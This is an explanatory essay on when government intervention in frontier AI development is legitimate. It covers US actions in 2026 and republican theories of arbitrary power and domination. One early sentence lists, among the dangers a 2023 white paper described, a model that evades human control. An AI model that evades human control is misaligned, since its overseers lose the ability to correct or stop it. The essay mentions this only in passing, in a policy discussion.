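# Legitimacy and limits of government intervention in frontier AI development

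## State powers over frontier AI and what makes their use legitimate

Governments intervene in frontier AI development when they stop, delay, compel, penalise or set conditions on the training or release of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few companies build these models, and until recently they alone decided when a model was ready and who could use it. In 2026 the US government began to take part in those decisions, sometimes under a statute and sometimes through requests that a company would find hard to refuse. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that place safety or transparency duties on developers.

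Government intervention in frontier AI development is legitimate if the government has the right to exercise the power it uses, regardless of whether the results are good. A government can make the world safer through an act it had no right to perform, or do harm while acting within its rights.

### Frontier models, training and deployment

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper with contributors from academia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The dangers the paper described included a model that lets a non-expert make a biological weapon, one that can carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, and one that evades human control.

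The word "could" matters in that definition because many precautions have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. It also gives considerable discretion to whoever judges the danger. Some of the paper's contributors preferred to define the frontier by novelty, so that a rule would cover any project pushing general capabilities beyond what already exists. A threshold of computing power leaves officials less discretion than either definition. The paper suggests 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs during training, as a possible threshold, and a developer can check that number in advance. But the threshold becomes less reliable over time, since better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, and it catches some harmless models.

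Training gives a model its abilities. The developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through specialised chips, often for months, to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Deployment means making the trained model available. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests to the model, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. This choice determines what a state can still do afterwards, because a company can withdraw a hosted model the same day, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have copied. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on public websites.

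In practice the two stages overlap. Before launch, staff use a model internally, contractors test it, and thieves may steal it. After launch, customers retrain it on their own data and give it abilities that the developer never tested. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted rules for the whole life of a model, including its development. But the state has the least evidence when it acts early. A model that does not yet exist has no test results, so an official who forbids it relies on a forecast.

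Few companies develop frontier models because doing so is expensive. The most advanced models already cost tens of millions of dollars to create in 2023. Running a finished model costs far less, so many people can use what a few companies make. When US officials met the signatories of a voluntary White House accord on AI on 3 December 2026, there were six, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026): SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. A government that wants to change what a very large public can do with AI therefore needs to deal with only a few companies.

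Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "chokepoint effect" for a state's ability to control others' access to a crucial node in a network. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) applies the idea to AI and argues that the second Trump administration organises its power around such nodes to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. Hosted deployment concentrates control further, because the developer can cut off every user at once. In June 2026, a single letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

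Concentration can benefit the companies too. The Just Security essay predicts that the leading firms will gain from a scheme that labels them "trusted partners" of the government and excludes smaller rivals. The arrangement also depends on training remaining expensive. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that if millions of people could build such models, regulators might have to focus on how the models are used instead of on their developers.

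### The powers a state can use

Eight powers cover most of what governments have used or considered.

| Power | How it works | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Information demands | The state requires a developer to report on its models, disclose accidents or admit auditors. | Any |
| Pre-release testing | Officials or outside experts examine a model before customers receive it. | Between training and release |
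| Licensing | The law forbids an activity to anyone without a permit and sets conditions for getting one. | Before training, before release, or both |
| Export controls | A developer needs permission before controlled technology reaches a foreign person, at home or abroad. | Release, and access by foreign staff |
| Exclusion from procurement | Agencies stop buying from a developer and may bar their contractors from using its products. | Sales after release |
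| Compelled supply | The state orders a developer to provide a model or service, or to serve government orders first. | Mostly after training |
| Shutdown orders | The state tells a developer to halt a training run or withdraw a model already in use. | During training or after release |
| Fines | A developer pays for breaking a rule, and the prospect of paying deters others. | After a breach |

The power to obtain information comes first in practice, because a regulator that knows nothing about a developer's models cannot set sensible conditions or prove a breach. The main argument for licensing is that fines punish only after the fact, which is inadequate if the harm is a pandemic. Anderljung and colleagues compared a licence to deploy a model with the approval that a drug needs before sale. They compared a licence to develop one with the special certificates that US law requires for experimental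 aircraft and the registration of people who hold dangerous pathogens. They would have reserved licensing for the riskiest activities, and only where other approaches looked inadequate.

Several of the remaining powers come from national-security and trade laws written for other goods. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so they can restrict what a company shares with its own foreign engineers. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using a company's technology, and Anthropic challenged the label in court (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). To compel supply, the US government usually uses the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require firms to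 put government orders ahead of others.

A power's name often doesn't describe its effect. An export control aimed at foreigners becomes a shutdown order if the company cannot sort its users by nationality. A voluntary test becomes something close to a licence if refusing it would harm the company more than the delay from taking it. Governments can also get what they want without a formal order by jawboning, which means pressing a private party through threats or hints. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the government, and the risk-analysis firm RANE attributes that decision to pressure from the administration.

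### Lawful, beneficial and legitimate

People debating these powers often confuse three questions: whether an intervention is lawful, whether its results are good, and whether the body that intervened had the right to do so in that way. An official accused of unfairness might reply that the statute allowed the order, or that the order averted a danger. Neither reply answers the complaint, which is about the third question.

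The legality of an intervention depends on the source of the state's authority. The Just Security essay argues that the president could not have imposed mandatory licensing of AI models without existing statutory authority or a new law from Congress, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. But an intervention can be lawful and still lack legitimacy. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal framework behind the June letter to Anthropic was at least plausible on its face, yet he called the letter "standardless". If a legislature let a minister ban any model he disliked, each ban would be lawful and some would do good, but developers and everyone who had relied on a banned model would still have a grievance.

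Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, offers a way to sort such grievances. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, begins from the claim that one party's power over another is open to objection whatever its purpose. It threatens the freedom of the person subject to it. It sets one party above another in a society of supposed equals. And when a few people shape the terms on which everyone lives, the public no longer governs itself. Meeting these objections takes three things:

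- **What** the power is for: its ends must be justified, such as preventing harm or distributing benefits fairly.
- **How** its holder uses it: like cases get like treatment, the people affected can learn the reasons and contest the decision, and officials who persistently abuse the power face review and dismissal.
- **Who** uses it: the decision-maker must have authority within the institution, and the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more that authority should come from them.

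Suppose cars speed past a school, and a man who lives nearby puts on a reflective jacket, stops drivers and collects fines, which he gives to the school. Traffic slows and the children are safer. The drivers are still entitled to object, however good his purpose and however fairly he treats them, because nobody gave him the authority to stop or fine them. A police officer has that authority, but if she stopped only the mayor's political opponents, she would be using it unfairly, even though traffic would still slow.

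Lazar wrote about the power that companies and public agencies exercise through AI. Applying his standards to the power that states hold over AI companies is only a small extension, since his list of fair procedures draws on the rule of law, a body of ideas that developed largely around the state. His concerns with freedom and equality fit less well, because these are primarily claims of individuals, and it is odd to treat a corporation with billions in revenue as a victim of social inequality. These concerns still apply to the employees, researchers and customers who lose access to a model, and the public has an interest in how its officials behave.

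Lazar illustrates the "who" standard with Google and Apple, which designed the Bluetooth protocol that phone-based contact tracing depended on during the COVID-19 pandemic. They chose a decentralised version that protected privacy but could not support the work of human contact tracers. Lazar argues that even if they struck the right balance, the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democracies. By the same reasoning, an AI company has no authority to decide how much risk of cyberattack everyone else should bear. This supports involving the state but leaves open which part of the state should decide. A legislature, an independent regulator and an intelligence agency have quite different claims to speak for the public.

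Lazar also allows that enough good can override the objections to a use of power, though the objections still stand. An official who halts a catastrophic training run without authority may have done the right thing, but acting without authority is still a wrong that someone has to answer for.

### From a warning in 2023 to practice in 2026

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2023. They argued for strong regulation but also listed ways it might go wrong. They wrote that regulation moves power from private actors to governments that answer to the public, but that the power to constrain frontier models has "real potential for abuse" by narrow political interests and by corrupt or authoritarian regimes. They asked where the authority should sit, what checks it needed, and how little power would be enough to regulate effectively. They left these questions unanswered, and the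 questions were less urgent then because, in their judgment, no deployed model yet appeared to have capabilities as severe as those they feared. In April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

US policy changed direction in the same period. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary testing commitments from leading developers (Mondaq, *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026) and issued an executive order on AI standards. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025 in favour of what the Hoover Institution (2026) calls a "light touch". On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which sets out a voluntary scheme for government access before release and disclaims any mandatory licensing (Federal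 Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The letter to Anthropic came on 12 June and OpenAI's restricted launch on 26 June. The six companies signed their voluntary accord on 29 September (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

Observers disagree about how much changed. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats the June order as a break with the past, while the Just Security essay describes the same preference for executive discretion that the administration had shown in other fields. The two readings are compatible. The administration still disliked formal regulation, and War on the Rocks calls it odd that such a government had effectively banned two of America's most capable models.

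The government's day-to-day practice is harder to establish. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, cites two unnamed people for the claim in its title, but a White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approves releases. By 13 October the administration had not published its review framework, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, treats as a de facto licensing system. Because outsiders have not seen the rules, they cannot check whether officials treat similar cases alike.

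### Strong powers and limits on them

The case for strong state powers starts with the harm a model could do to people who never agreed to the risk, for example by helping attackers disable hospitals or make pathogens. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to protect these people. Without public power, unelected executives decide how much danger everyone faces. In a statement included in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Representative Lori Trahan complains that no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong. A business leaders' group cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* wants the government to be able to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models.

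The case for limiting these powers rests on how officials might use them. Officials can misjudge a technology that its own developers struggle to predict, and a mistaken ban takes a tool away from defenders and scientists. They can also favour some companies over others. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the White House needs only a supply chain designation or an export control to retaliate against a company, with few or no checks. Officials can also censor, and critics quoted in Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* call the June export controls a prior restraint, a legal bar on expression before it is published.

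Many participants hold both positions. Days before the Commerce letter, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. Rozenshtein quotes him asking in the same essay for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Cato considers the informal scheme worse than formal licensing and wants Congress to act. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* proposes publishing the criteria that expose a company to restriction while allowing some technical details to stay classified. These participants still disagree about what makes a decision arbitrary. Republican political philosophers give "arbitrary" a precise meaning, under which a power can dominate the people subject to it even when its holder does not use it.

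## When power over someone counts as arbitrary

The best-known modern account of arbitrary power comes from Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton University. Philosophers call his theory republican after the ancient Roman republic, not the US political party. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the central republican value is political liberty, understood as "independence from arbitrary power". Roman writers contrasted the free person (*liber*) with the slave, who depended on the will of a master (*dominus*). In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) takes from them the idea that people who depend on another's will are unfree, even if they are treated gently.

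### The kindly master

Suppose a slave has a kind master who never interferes with his choices and lets him work, marry and travel as he likes. The Romans still counted him as unfree, and Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, agrees with them. The slave does as he wishes only because his master lets him, and the master could change his mind at any time. The master has this power even if he does not want it. Pettit sees the same relationship today where law or custom gives a husband powers that his wife lacks, and where an employer can fire workers at will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) describes the position as one in which how you fare depends on someone else's decisions and you have no recourse against them.

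Pettit argues for this view by improving on two older ones. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that a person is free in a choice if nothing prevents him from doing what he wants. Isaiah Berlin pointed out in the twentieth century that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Berlin concluded that all of a person's options must be open, including those he does not want, and he compared them to doors. Pettit adds that if a doorkeeper can shut any door whenever he likes, a person needs the doorkeeper's permission even when every door is open. Berlin's argument about the prisoner also works against his own view, because if freedom were only a lack of interference, a slave could free himself by flattering his master into leaving him alone.

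Pettit defines interference as removing one of a person's options, replacing it with another, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A fine replaces an option because the person can no longer choose the original without paying. One agent dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's choices "at will, or more or less at will". Republicans call this power arbitrary, meaning that the power itself is unchecked, however it is used. A kindly master's power over a slave is therefore arbitrary even if all his decisions are sensible.

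Domination can therefore occur without interference, as the slave's case shows. Interference can also occur without domination. Suppose a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. If he asks for it one evening and she refuses, she interferes with his choice, but she does so on his instructions, so he is not at her mercy. Republicans hope citizens can have a similar relation to the laws that restrict them. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought every coercive law takes away some liberty. For Pettit, a law that stops employers from firing people at will restricts the employer but makes the employee freer.

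Domination comes in degrees. It is greater when the powerful party can interfere easily and at little risk, can impose heavier penalties, or has a lasting advantage rather than a momentary one like a mugger's. Pettit is mainly concerned with domination over the basic liberties, such as speech, association, movement, changing jobs, and owning and trading property under accepted rules. People have enough protection in these choices if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which he calls the "eyeball test." The test applies to individuals, and Pettit assumes that domination of a collective body matters only through its effect on the people in it, which complicates any claim that a company is dominated.

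### Rules, interests and control

A state strong enough to protect people from each other is also strong enough to dominate them. So republicans need to explain how a state can have power over citizens without that power being arbitrary. They have given at least three explanations.

In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, the political theorist Frank Lovett departs from the mainstream republican conception. He argues that power is not arbitrary if effective rules and procedures bind its holder and the people concerned know those rules and procedures. This has a practical advantage, since an outsider can check whether an official followed a published rule without deciding whether the rule is good. But it also means that officials who apply racial segregation laws strictly and predictably do not hold arbitrary power. A defender can reply that segregation is unjust for other reasons, and that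 a definition of arbitrary power does not have to cover every injustice.

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit relied on interests instead. On this account, power is not arbitrary if something forces its holder to track the interests of the people it affects. These must be interests that people state or would readily state for themselves, so an official cannot invent a hidden interest and claim to serve it. Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014) explains that something must make a state pursue the common good, because a state that is free not to might pursue it only on a whim.

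The tracking account rules out segregation, but it leaves open who forces the powerful to serve the interests of those under their power. Suppose a magistrate compels the kindly master to serve his slave's interests, and the slave has no say over the magistrate. The master's power is no longer unchecked, but the slave now depends on the magistrate's will. People also disagree about what their interests require, and whoever settles the disagreement has considerable power over everyone else.

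Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* that insofar as citizens share equally in control over those in power, state coercion does not dominate them. They are then in roughly the position of the man who gave away his key, except that they share control with millions of others.

Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, applies this idea to a state's legitimacy, meaning the moral justification of how it exercises power over its citizens. He rejects theories that base legitimacy on the benefits a state delivers or on the expertise and virtue of the people who run it. His objection is republican: a generous or expert government could still hold its citizens in its power, as a generous master does. For Pettit, citizens must share equally in imposing a discipline on what the state does in their name, though he does not require every citizen to consent or the people to command the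 state directly.

Legitimacy in this sense also obliges citizens who oppose a law to keep their opposition within the system, which includes courts, elections, protest and open civil disobedience in which they accept the punishment. By the same reasoning, the managers of an AI company could challenge a legitimate state's order in court or campaign against the order, but they could not secretly evade it. Pettit thinks the duty to obey a law depends mainly on whether that law is fair, not on whether the state is legitimate.

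### Popular control and tough luck

Citizens can influence a government without controlling it. In *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2013) requires their influence to be individualised, unconditioned and efficacious.

- **Individualised** influence belongs to each person on equal terms, and not just to the people as a mass. A minority that loses every vote because of who its members are does not have it.
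- **Unconditioned** influence does not depend on the goodwill of the government or anyone else. If a minister consults the public only when he feels like it, the public has influence by his permission, much as the slave has free time.
- **Efficacious** influence is strong enough to affect what the state does. A consultation fails this condition if officials file the replies and carry on as before.

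The influence also has to push the government in a direction that people can accept, at least if they are willing to live on equal terms with others. Voters who change a government's decisions at random affect it without controlling it.

Pettit describes three kinds of institution that could provide such control. The first limits what officials can do, and includes the rule of law, separate branches of government, entrenched rights, and a requirement to justify decisions by considerations that all sides regard as relevant. The second lets people challenge decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. The third determines who holds office. Pettit thinks specialised bodies such as courts and statistics offices should have appointed rather than elected members, working under rules of transparency and accountability, because elections would tempt them to please their supporters. This reasoning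 would also favour an appointed AI regulator, so popular control does not require a public vote on each model.

These institutions deal with different dangers. A state has what Pettit calls discriminatory power if it can treat individuals in similar cases differently as it likes. A regulator with this power could delay one company's model and approve a rival's equally risky one. The remedy is general and stable law, with independent courts to enforce it. A state has discretionary power if it must treat everyone alike but can choose whatever uniform law it wants. Courts that insist on equal treatment cannot fix this, because a bad rule can apply to everyone equally. People also need elections and opportunities to contest the law itself.

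Even a well-controlled state sometimes disappoints people, for example by building a prison next to a woman's house. Pettit's "tough luck" test is whether the decision-making system gives her good reason to think that she was merely unlucky, and that the decision need not reflect officials' hostility or indifference to her. If she had an equal share in controlling the process and the prison had to go somewhere, she can be disappointed without having grounds for resentment. She has no such reassurance if officials can put prisons wherever their critics live.

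In his 2026 paper, Pettit qualifies the test. A decision can pass even if some officials were hostile, provided that the system, operating properly, would have produced the same decision without their hostility. The homeowner's own opinion does not determine whether the decision passes, since she may wrongly believe that hostility changed the outcome. Even if the decision passes, she can still challenge it and try to get it reversed.

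The qualification about hostility makes the test hard to apply, because somebody has to work out what officials without the grudge would have done. Philosophers also disagree about how wide a range of such counterfactual conditions a safeguard must cover. The test is also limited to how the state makes decisions. If a society chose its slaves by a fair lottery, the losers could call it bad luck, but they would still be unfree. The eyeball test rules this out, because slaves have good reason to fear their masters. Pettit calls his remarks on popular control sketchy and says they are meant to show that the idea is coherent. He leaves open whether a state could build institutions that pass the test.

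### One delay order under three accounts

Suppose a government safety office orders a developer to hold back a new model for 90 days because the model did well on a test of breaking into computer networks. The developer loses three months of sales, and a hospital that had planned to use the model to find weaknesses in its own network has to wait. The same order could come from quite different systems of government.

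**An inherited limit.** Years ago a military council wrote a maximum test score into the constitution and then gave up power. Everyone knows the limit, the office must apply it, and courts overturn any order that departs from it. But the council chose the number to impress foreign governments, the limit protects hardly anyone, and nobody can amend it. The office's power is not arbitrary on Lovett's account, because a known and effective rule binds it. It is arbitrary on the tracking account, because nothing makes the office serve the people it affects, and on the control account, because no living citizen shares control of the rule.

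**A closed panel.** No published rule limits the office's power, but the office needs the agreement of a panel of hospital engineers, software makers and security researchers, who choose their own successors and meet in private. Each member's institution loses heavily if a dangerous model gets out or a useful one is held back, so the panel is under strong pressure to weigh everyone's interests accurately. The power is therefore not arbitrary on the tracking account. It is arbitrary on Lovett's account, because no known rule limits what the panel may decide. The need for the panel's agreement is a procedure, but it binds only the office. The power is also arbitrary on the control account, because the public cannot choose the members, remove them or appeal against them.

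**A mistaken statute.** After an attack shuts several hospitals, frightened voters press their legislature for a strict limit on AI models. The legislature debates openly and passes one that applies to every developer and lets anyone challenge an order in court. The limit turns out to be a mistake, because attackers get similar models from abroad while hospitals go without a tool that would have helped them. The power is not arbitrary on Lovett's account. Nor is it arbitrary on the control account, which treats the hospitals' loss as tough luck because they had the same share of control as everyone else. It is arbitrary on the tracking account, because nothing forced legislators to put people's interest in working hospitals ahead of their fear.

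| Source of the 90-day order | Rules (Lovett) | Interests (Pettit 1997) | Control (Pettit, *On the People's Terms*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited limit | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Closed panel | Arbitrary | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Mistaken statute | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary | Not arbitrary |

The verdict on the statute is the most debatable. Pettit's 1997 account concerned interests that people would readily avow, and democratic debate is one of the main ways to find out what those are. If voters still want the strict limit after hearing about the hospitals, it is harder to say that the law ignores their interests.

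An inspector could not tell from the order alone whether the power behind it was arbitrary, because the model and the length of the delay are the same in every case. She would need to know who could have changed the decision and what would have stopped the office from deciding differently.

The tracking account is the hardest to use for frontier AI. When an official has to decide whether to delay a model, nobody may know yet whether it will help attackers more than defenders, so nobody can be confident which decision serves the public. Lovett's and Pettit's accounts are easier to apply because people can check in advance whether officials are bound by rules and whether the public has ways to control them. The two accounts overlap, since Pettit counts the rule of law among the means of popular control, and a regulator with no rules at all would probably fail on both. They differ mainly on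 strict rules that the public had no part in making. Lovett's account is enough to condemn officials who make up their standards as they go along, but a critic needs Pettit's to object to a decree that officials apply strictly but the public had no say in.

### Kolodny's objection

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the Berkeley philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that the complaint against a master's power is about subordination, standing below another person in a social hierarchy. He thinks republicans have misidentified this complaint. Pettit quotes his remark that the state "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". On this view, someone who objects to an official's power is objecting to having another person set above her.

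Subordination differs from domination in several ways. A person can be someone's inferior because she has less influence over third parties or gets less respect, even if the other person has no power to interfere with her. The parties also have to register the difference in power, by using it, welcoming it or submitting to it. Only individuals can be superior or inferior, so a state or company cannot subordinate anyone, although the people in charge of it can. Kolodny thinks inequalities of power are less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if they are brief, limited in scope or easy to escape.

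The power of a state is none of these things, so Kolodny looks for other conditions that would stop its officials from being anyone's superiors. Impersonal reasons must justify the officials' power, and officials must use it only for such reasons. Their decisions must also apply to them. Citizens must have equal opportunities to influence those decisions, and officials must answer to citizens without citizens having to answer to them in the same way. Kolodny leaves open whether all of these conditions, including equal influence, are necessary.

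He also argues that the republican ideal is impossible to achieve. Any group of people could in theory band together and interfere with you, so it seems everyone is always dominated. Giving the people power to check the state would only create another master, since they could remove the check and let the state do as it liked.

Pettit replies that an existing agent with power over you dominates you now, whereas a group that might form is a danger to worry about in proportion to its probability. He also denies that a people able to check its government must be able to turn on an individual. Drivers who follow the rules of the road jointly avoid collisions, but this gives them no joint plan for attacking cyclists. Similarly, elections and court challenges give citizens ready-made ways to restrain officials without giving them a plan for persecuting a neighbour. Pettit admits that citizens might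 use these means to change the constitution and then leave some people unprotected, but he regards this as a risk of future domination rather than present domination.

Pettit accepts that subordination is a real wrong but denies that it replaces domination. Slavery was wrong in many ways at once, so the example cannot show which wrong matters most. He then turns to Torvald and Nora, the husband and wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. If Torvald has legal power over Nora but has goodwill toward her and regrets that power, she may not be subordinate to him, since he neither uses nor welcomes it, but he still has it. Kolodny's view also allows the weaker party to end her subordination by refusing to submit, and Pettit finds it troubling that she would then be to blame for her subordination if she submitted.

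The example is effective against anyone who thinks goodwill is enough, but Kolodny may not think that. Pettit concedes that it is not entirely clear whether Kolodny means his conditions for officials as legal constraints or as ideals that officials should follow by choice. If they are legal constraints, the two philosophers would recommend many of the same institutions.

For a regulator, the dispute determines how much protection has to come from outside the agency. Suppose the head of an AI agency has the power to delay any model, but she adopts a code of conduct, gives reasons and never favours a company. If Kolodny's conditions are only ideals, this conduct may be enough. Pettit would say that developers and users still depend on her, because she or her successor could drop the code. On his view, the agency would need a statute that limits the power and someone outside the agency who could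 enforce the limits.

The two views also differ over secret powers. On Pettit's view, a person can be dominated without knowing it, so an undisclosed and unchecked power to block models is objectionable even before an official uses it. Kolodny holds that nobody is subordinate until someone notices the difference in power.

### Justification and fair procedure without popular control

Many liberals would accept less than Pettit demands. Berlin wrote that there is "no necessary connection between individual liberty and democratic rule". He saw some value in democracy, but thought an undemocratic government could leave people alone and a democratic one could interfere constantly. To such a liberal, an order to delay a model restricts freedom whoever controls the office that issues it, and the important question is whether the state can justify the restriction.

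On one version of this view, the law needs a public justification. John Rawls argued that political power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse in light of principles acceptable to them as free and equal. The 90-day order would then need reasons that people with different religions, politics and business interests could all accept, such as preventing attacks on hospitals. Helping a company whose owner supports the president is not such a reason.

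Others, such as the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, put more weight on fair procedure. Waldron emphasises that people keep disagreeing about justice even when they reason in good faith. No law will seem justified to everyone, so a law earns respect by coming from a process that gives each person's view equal weight. The mistaken statute would meet this standard, but the inherited limit would not.

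Pettit and these liberals agree on many cases. Like them, he wants a fair process and wants officials to rely on reasons that all sides regard as relevant. But a standard of public justification is easier to meet, because it can apply to a decision without anyone settling who controls the state. It also doesn't require proof that citizens' influence is effective, which would be difficult to provide in any large democracy.

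The disagreement is sharpest over power that its holder has not abused. Suppose a fairly enacted law lets a minister ban any model, and so far he has banned only dangerous ones, for reasons nearly everyone accepts. A liberal can weigh the risk of future abuse against the benefit of being able to act fast. On Pettit's view, if nothing effectively checks the minister, everyone whose basic liberties he could restrict already depends on his goodwill.

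## Domination between states, developers and the public

A minister who can ban any model has power over the company that built it, but the company also has power over other people. Its managers can withdraw the model from a hospital that relies on it, or release a new one that makes the hospital easier to attack. Republican political theorists call domination by the state *imperium* and domination by private parties, such as employers and companies, *dominium*. Officials who control a developer can combine the two by using it to control what its customers read, write and do.

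### The state over developers

In the United States, several parts of the government have power over developers. The Commerce Department controls exports, the Pentagon decides which suppliers its contractors may use, and the White House can pressure a company without issuing an order. Their decisions affect the developer first, and then its staff, investors and customers.

Officials who can stop a model more or less at will have arbitrary power over its developer. The developer can sue, lobby Congress or complain in public, but lawsuits are slow, and a company that will need the same officials' cooperation for its next model has a reason to keep quiet. A chief executive who praises the president because a review is pending is in much the same position as a slave who flatters his master. Officials have far less arbitrary power if they must apply a published limit and a court can suspend their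 orders within days.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that governments also rely on the companies they regulate for their own operations, and in some cases for investment and taxes. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but in early 2026 it had no legal right to see them and could not block a launch, and developers could stop cooperating at any time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) concludes that the companies hold all the power in this relationship. A British official therefore cannot threaten an American developer in the ways a US official can.

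### Developers over the public

The argument that developers already dominate the public starts from the fact that a developer's managers usually decide alone whether to release, change or withdraw a model. These decisions alter the options of many people, including some who have never used the model. Hardly any of those people can appeal to a body that could overturn the decision. A customer can cancel her subscription, but a fraudster can still use the model against her. The public therefore depends on the managers' goodwill, even when the managers are careful.

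Rosenbacke and colleagues support the claim that people cannot contest these decisions, writing that outsiders can ask, warn or publish at most laboratories but cannot stop anything. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and OpenAI made the same commitment. This access should help evaluators detect more problems, but it does not by itself give them authority to halt a release.

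The paper proposes that laboratories begin by publishing who makes each decision and who can stop it, because they can do this without waiting for their rivals. Publication would not end domination, since managers could read the complaints and change nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that it is only a start and expect contracts and laws to later give outsiders the power to stop a release.

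Releasing a dangerous model is less obviously interference. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, it is the criminal who interferes with the patients, and the developer may not have known that the attack was possible. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) gives the example of a train passenger who unknowingly takes a stranger's favourite seat, which upsets her plans but does her no injustice. According to Pettit, an agent who does not know it has the means to interfere lacks the power to do so.

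But a developer that has tested its model does know what the model can do. Suppose a locksmith has keys to every house in a town and may give copies to anyone he likes. The residents are at his mercy even if he never enters one of their houses. A developer is in a similar position if it can release a model to anyone and knows that the model can break into hospital networks. A developer that releases a dangerous model by mistake has exposed people to harm. That may be just as serious, but it is a different complaint from domination.

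A developer's power over its own customers is easier to establish. It can withdraw a model, which removes an option, or quietly alter the model so that it misleads people. Pettit does not think people need protection from interference that burdens them very little, so how serious this power is depends partly on what alternatives customers have. A hospital that has spent a year building its records system around one model has much more to fear than a student who can switch to a rival's model in an afternoon.

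### Studies of algorithms and healthcare

Philosophers have applied the theory in most detail to older and narrower systems. Hamilton examines the algorithms that choose advertisements and social media posts. In one example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browsing window because ring advertisements might otherwise appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. He changes his behaviour even though nobody has interfered with him. Hamilton also argues that these algorithms shape what people think and give company executives and foreign groups the power to influence elections.

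The ring example is weak evidence of domination, since opening a private window is a small inconvenience. The argument about elections is stronger because voting is part of how citizens control their government. Hamilton thinks national authorities struggle to hold technology companies to account because the companies operate across borders and change their products faster than regulators can respond.

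Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, studies AI in healthcare and public administration. She separates the "shapers" of a system, who develop and deploy it, from the "affected", who use it or live with its decisions. She finds three sources of domination:

- The shapers make the important decisions about the system.
- The system's workings are opaque, so it can be hard to establish who is responsible for a harmful result.
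- Social and legal structures strengthen the shapers and make their decisions hard to challenge.

If an AI system wrongly denies a patient treatment, she may become too ill to find a job. An explanation would help her understand the decision but give her no control over it. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, compares this to living under a dictator who tells his subjects exactly when, how and why he will interfere with them. They know more, but nothing forces him to serve their interests. Maas also worries that developers could invite patients to help design a system and then ignore their views. She wants laws that give participation "teeth", so that people can insist on having their views taken into account.

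Hamilton and Maas show how domination could arise but do not measure how often it does. Their cases also differ from frontier AI. A patient usually deals with a hospital rather than with the company that built the underlying model, and the hospital may be able to overrule the system or change supplier. A law that lets patients appeal to a doctor could protect them without giving the state any power over the developer's releases.

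### Rost's rating of voluntary commitments

Tony Rost, who directs an institute on the governance of superintelligence, has assessed six arrangements for governing AI, including the developers' own safety commitments and an arrangement borrowed from nuclear inspection. He rated each one strong, adequate, strained or failing on legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or halt a system, non-domination, whether decisions are made at the right level, and resilience. On non-domination, he asked whether people keep effective means of contesting the decisions that affect them.

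| Arrangement | Non-domination | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing algorithms in US courts | Strained | Defendants cannot inspect the algorithm or challenge it except through a general appeal. |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Patients and doctors can decline a device's advice, though they may not understand its reasoning. |
| EU AI Act | Strained | People have a right to an explanation, but weak enforcement limits its use. |
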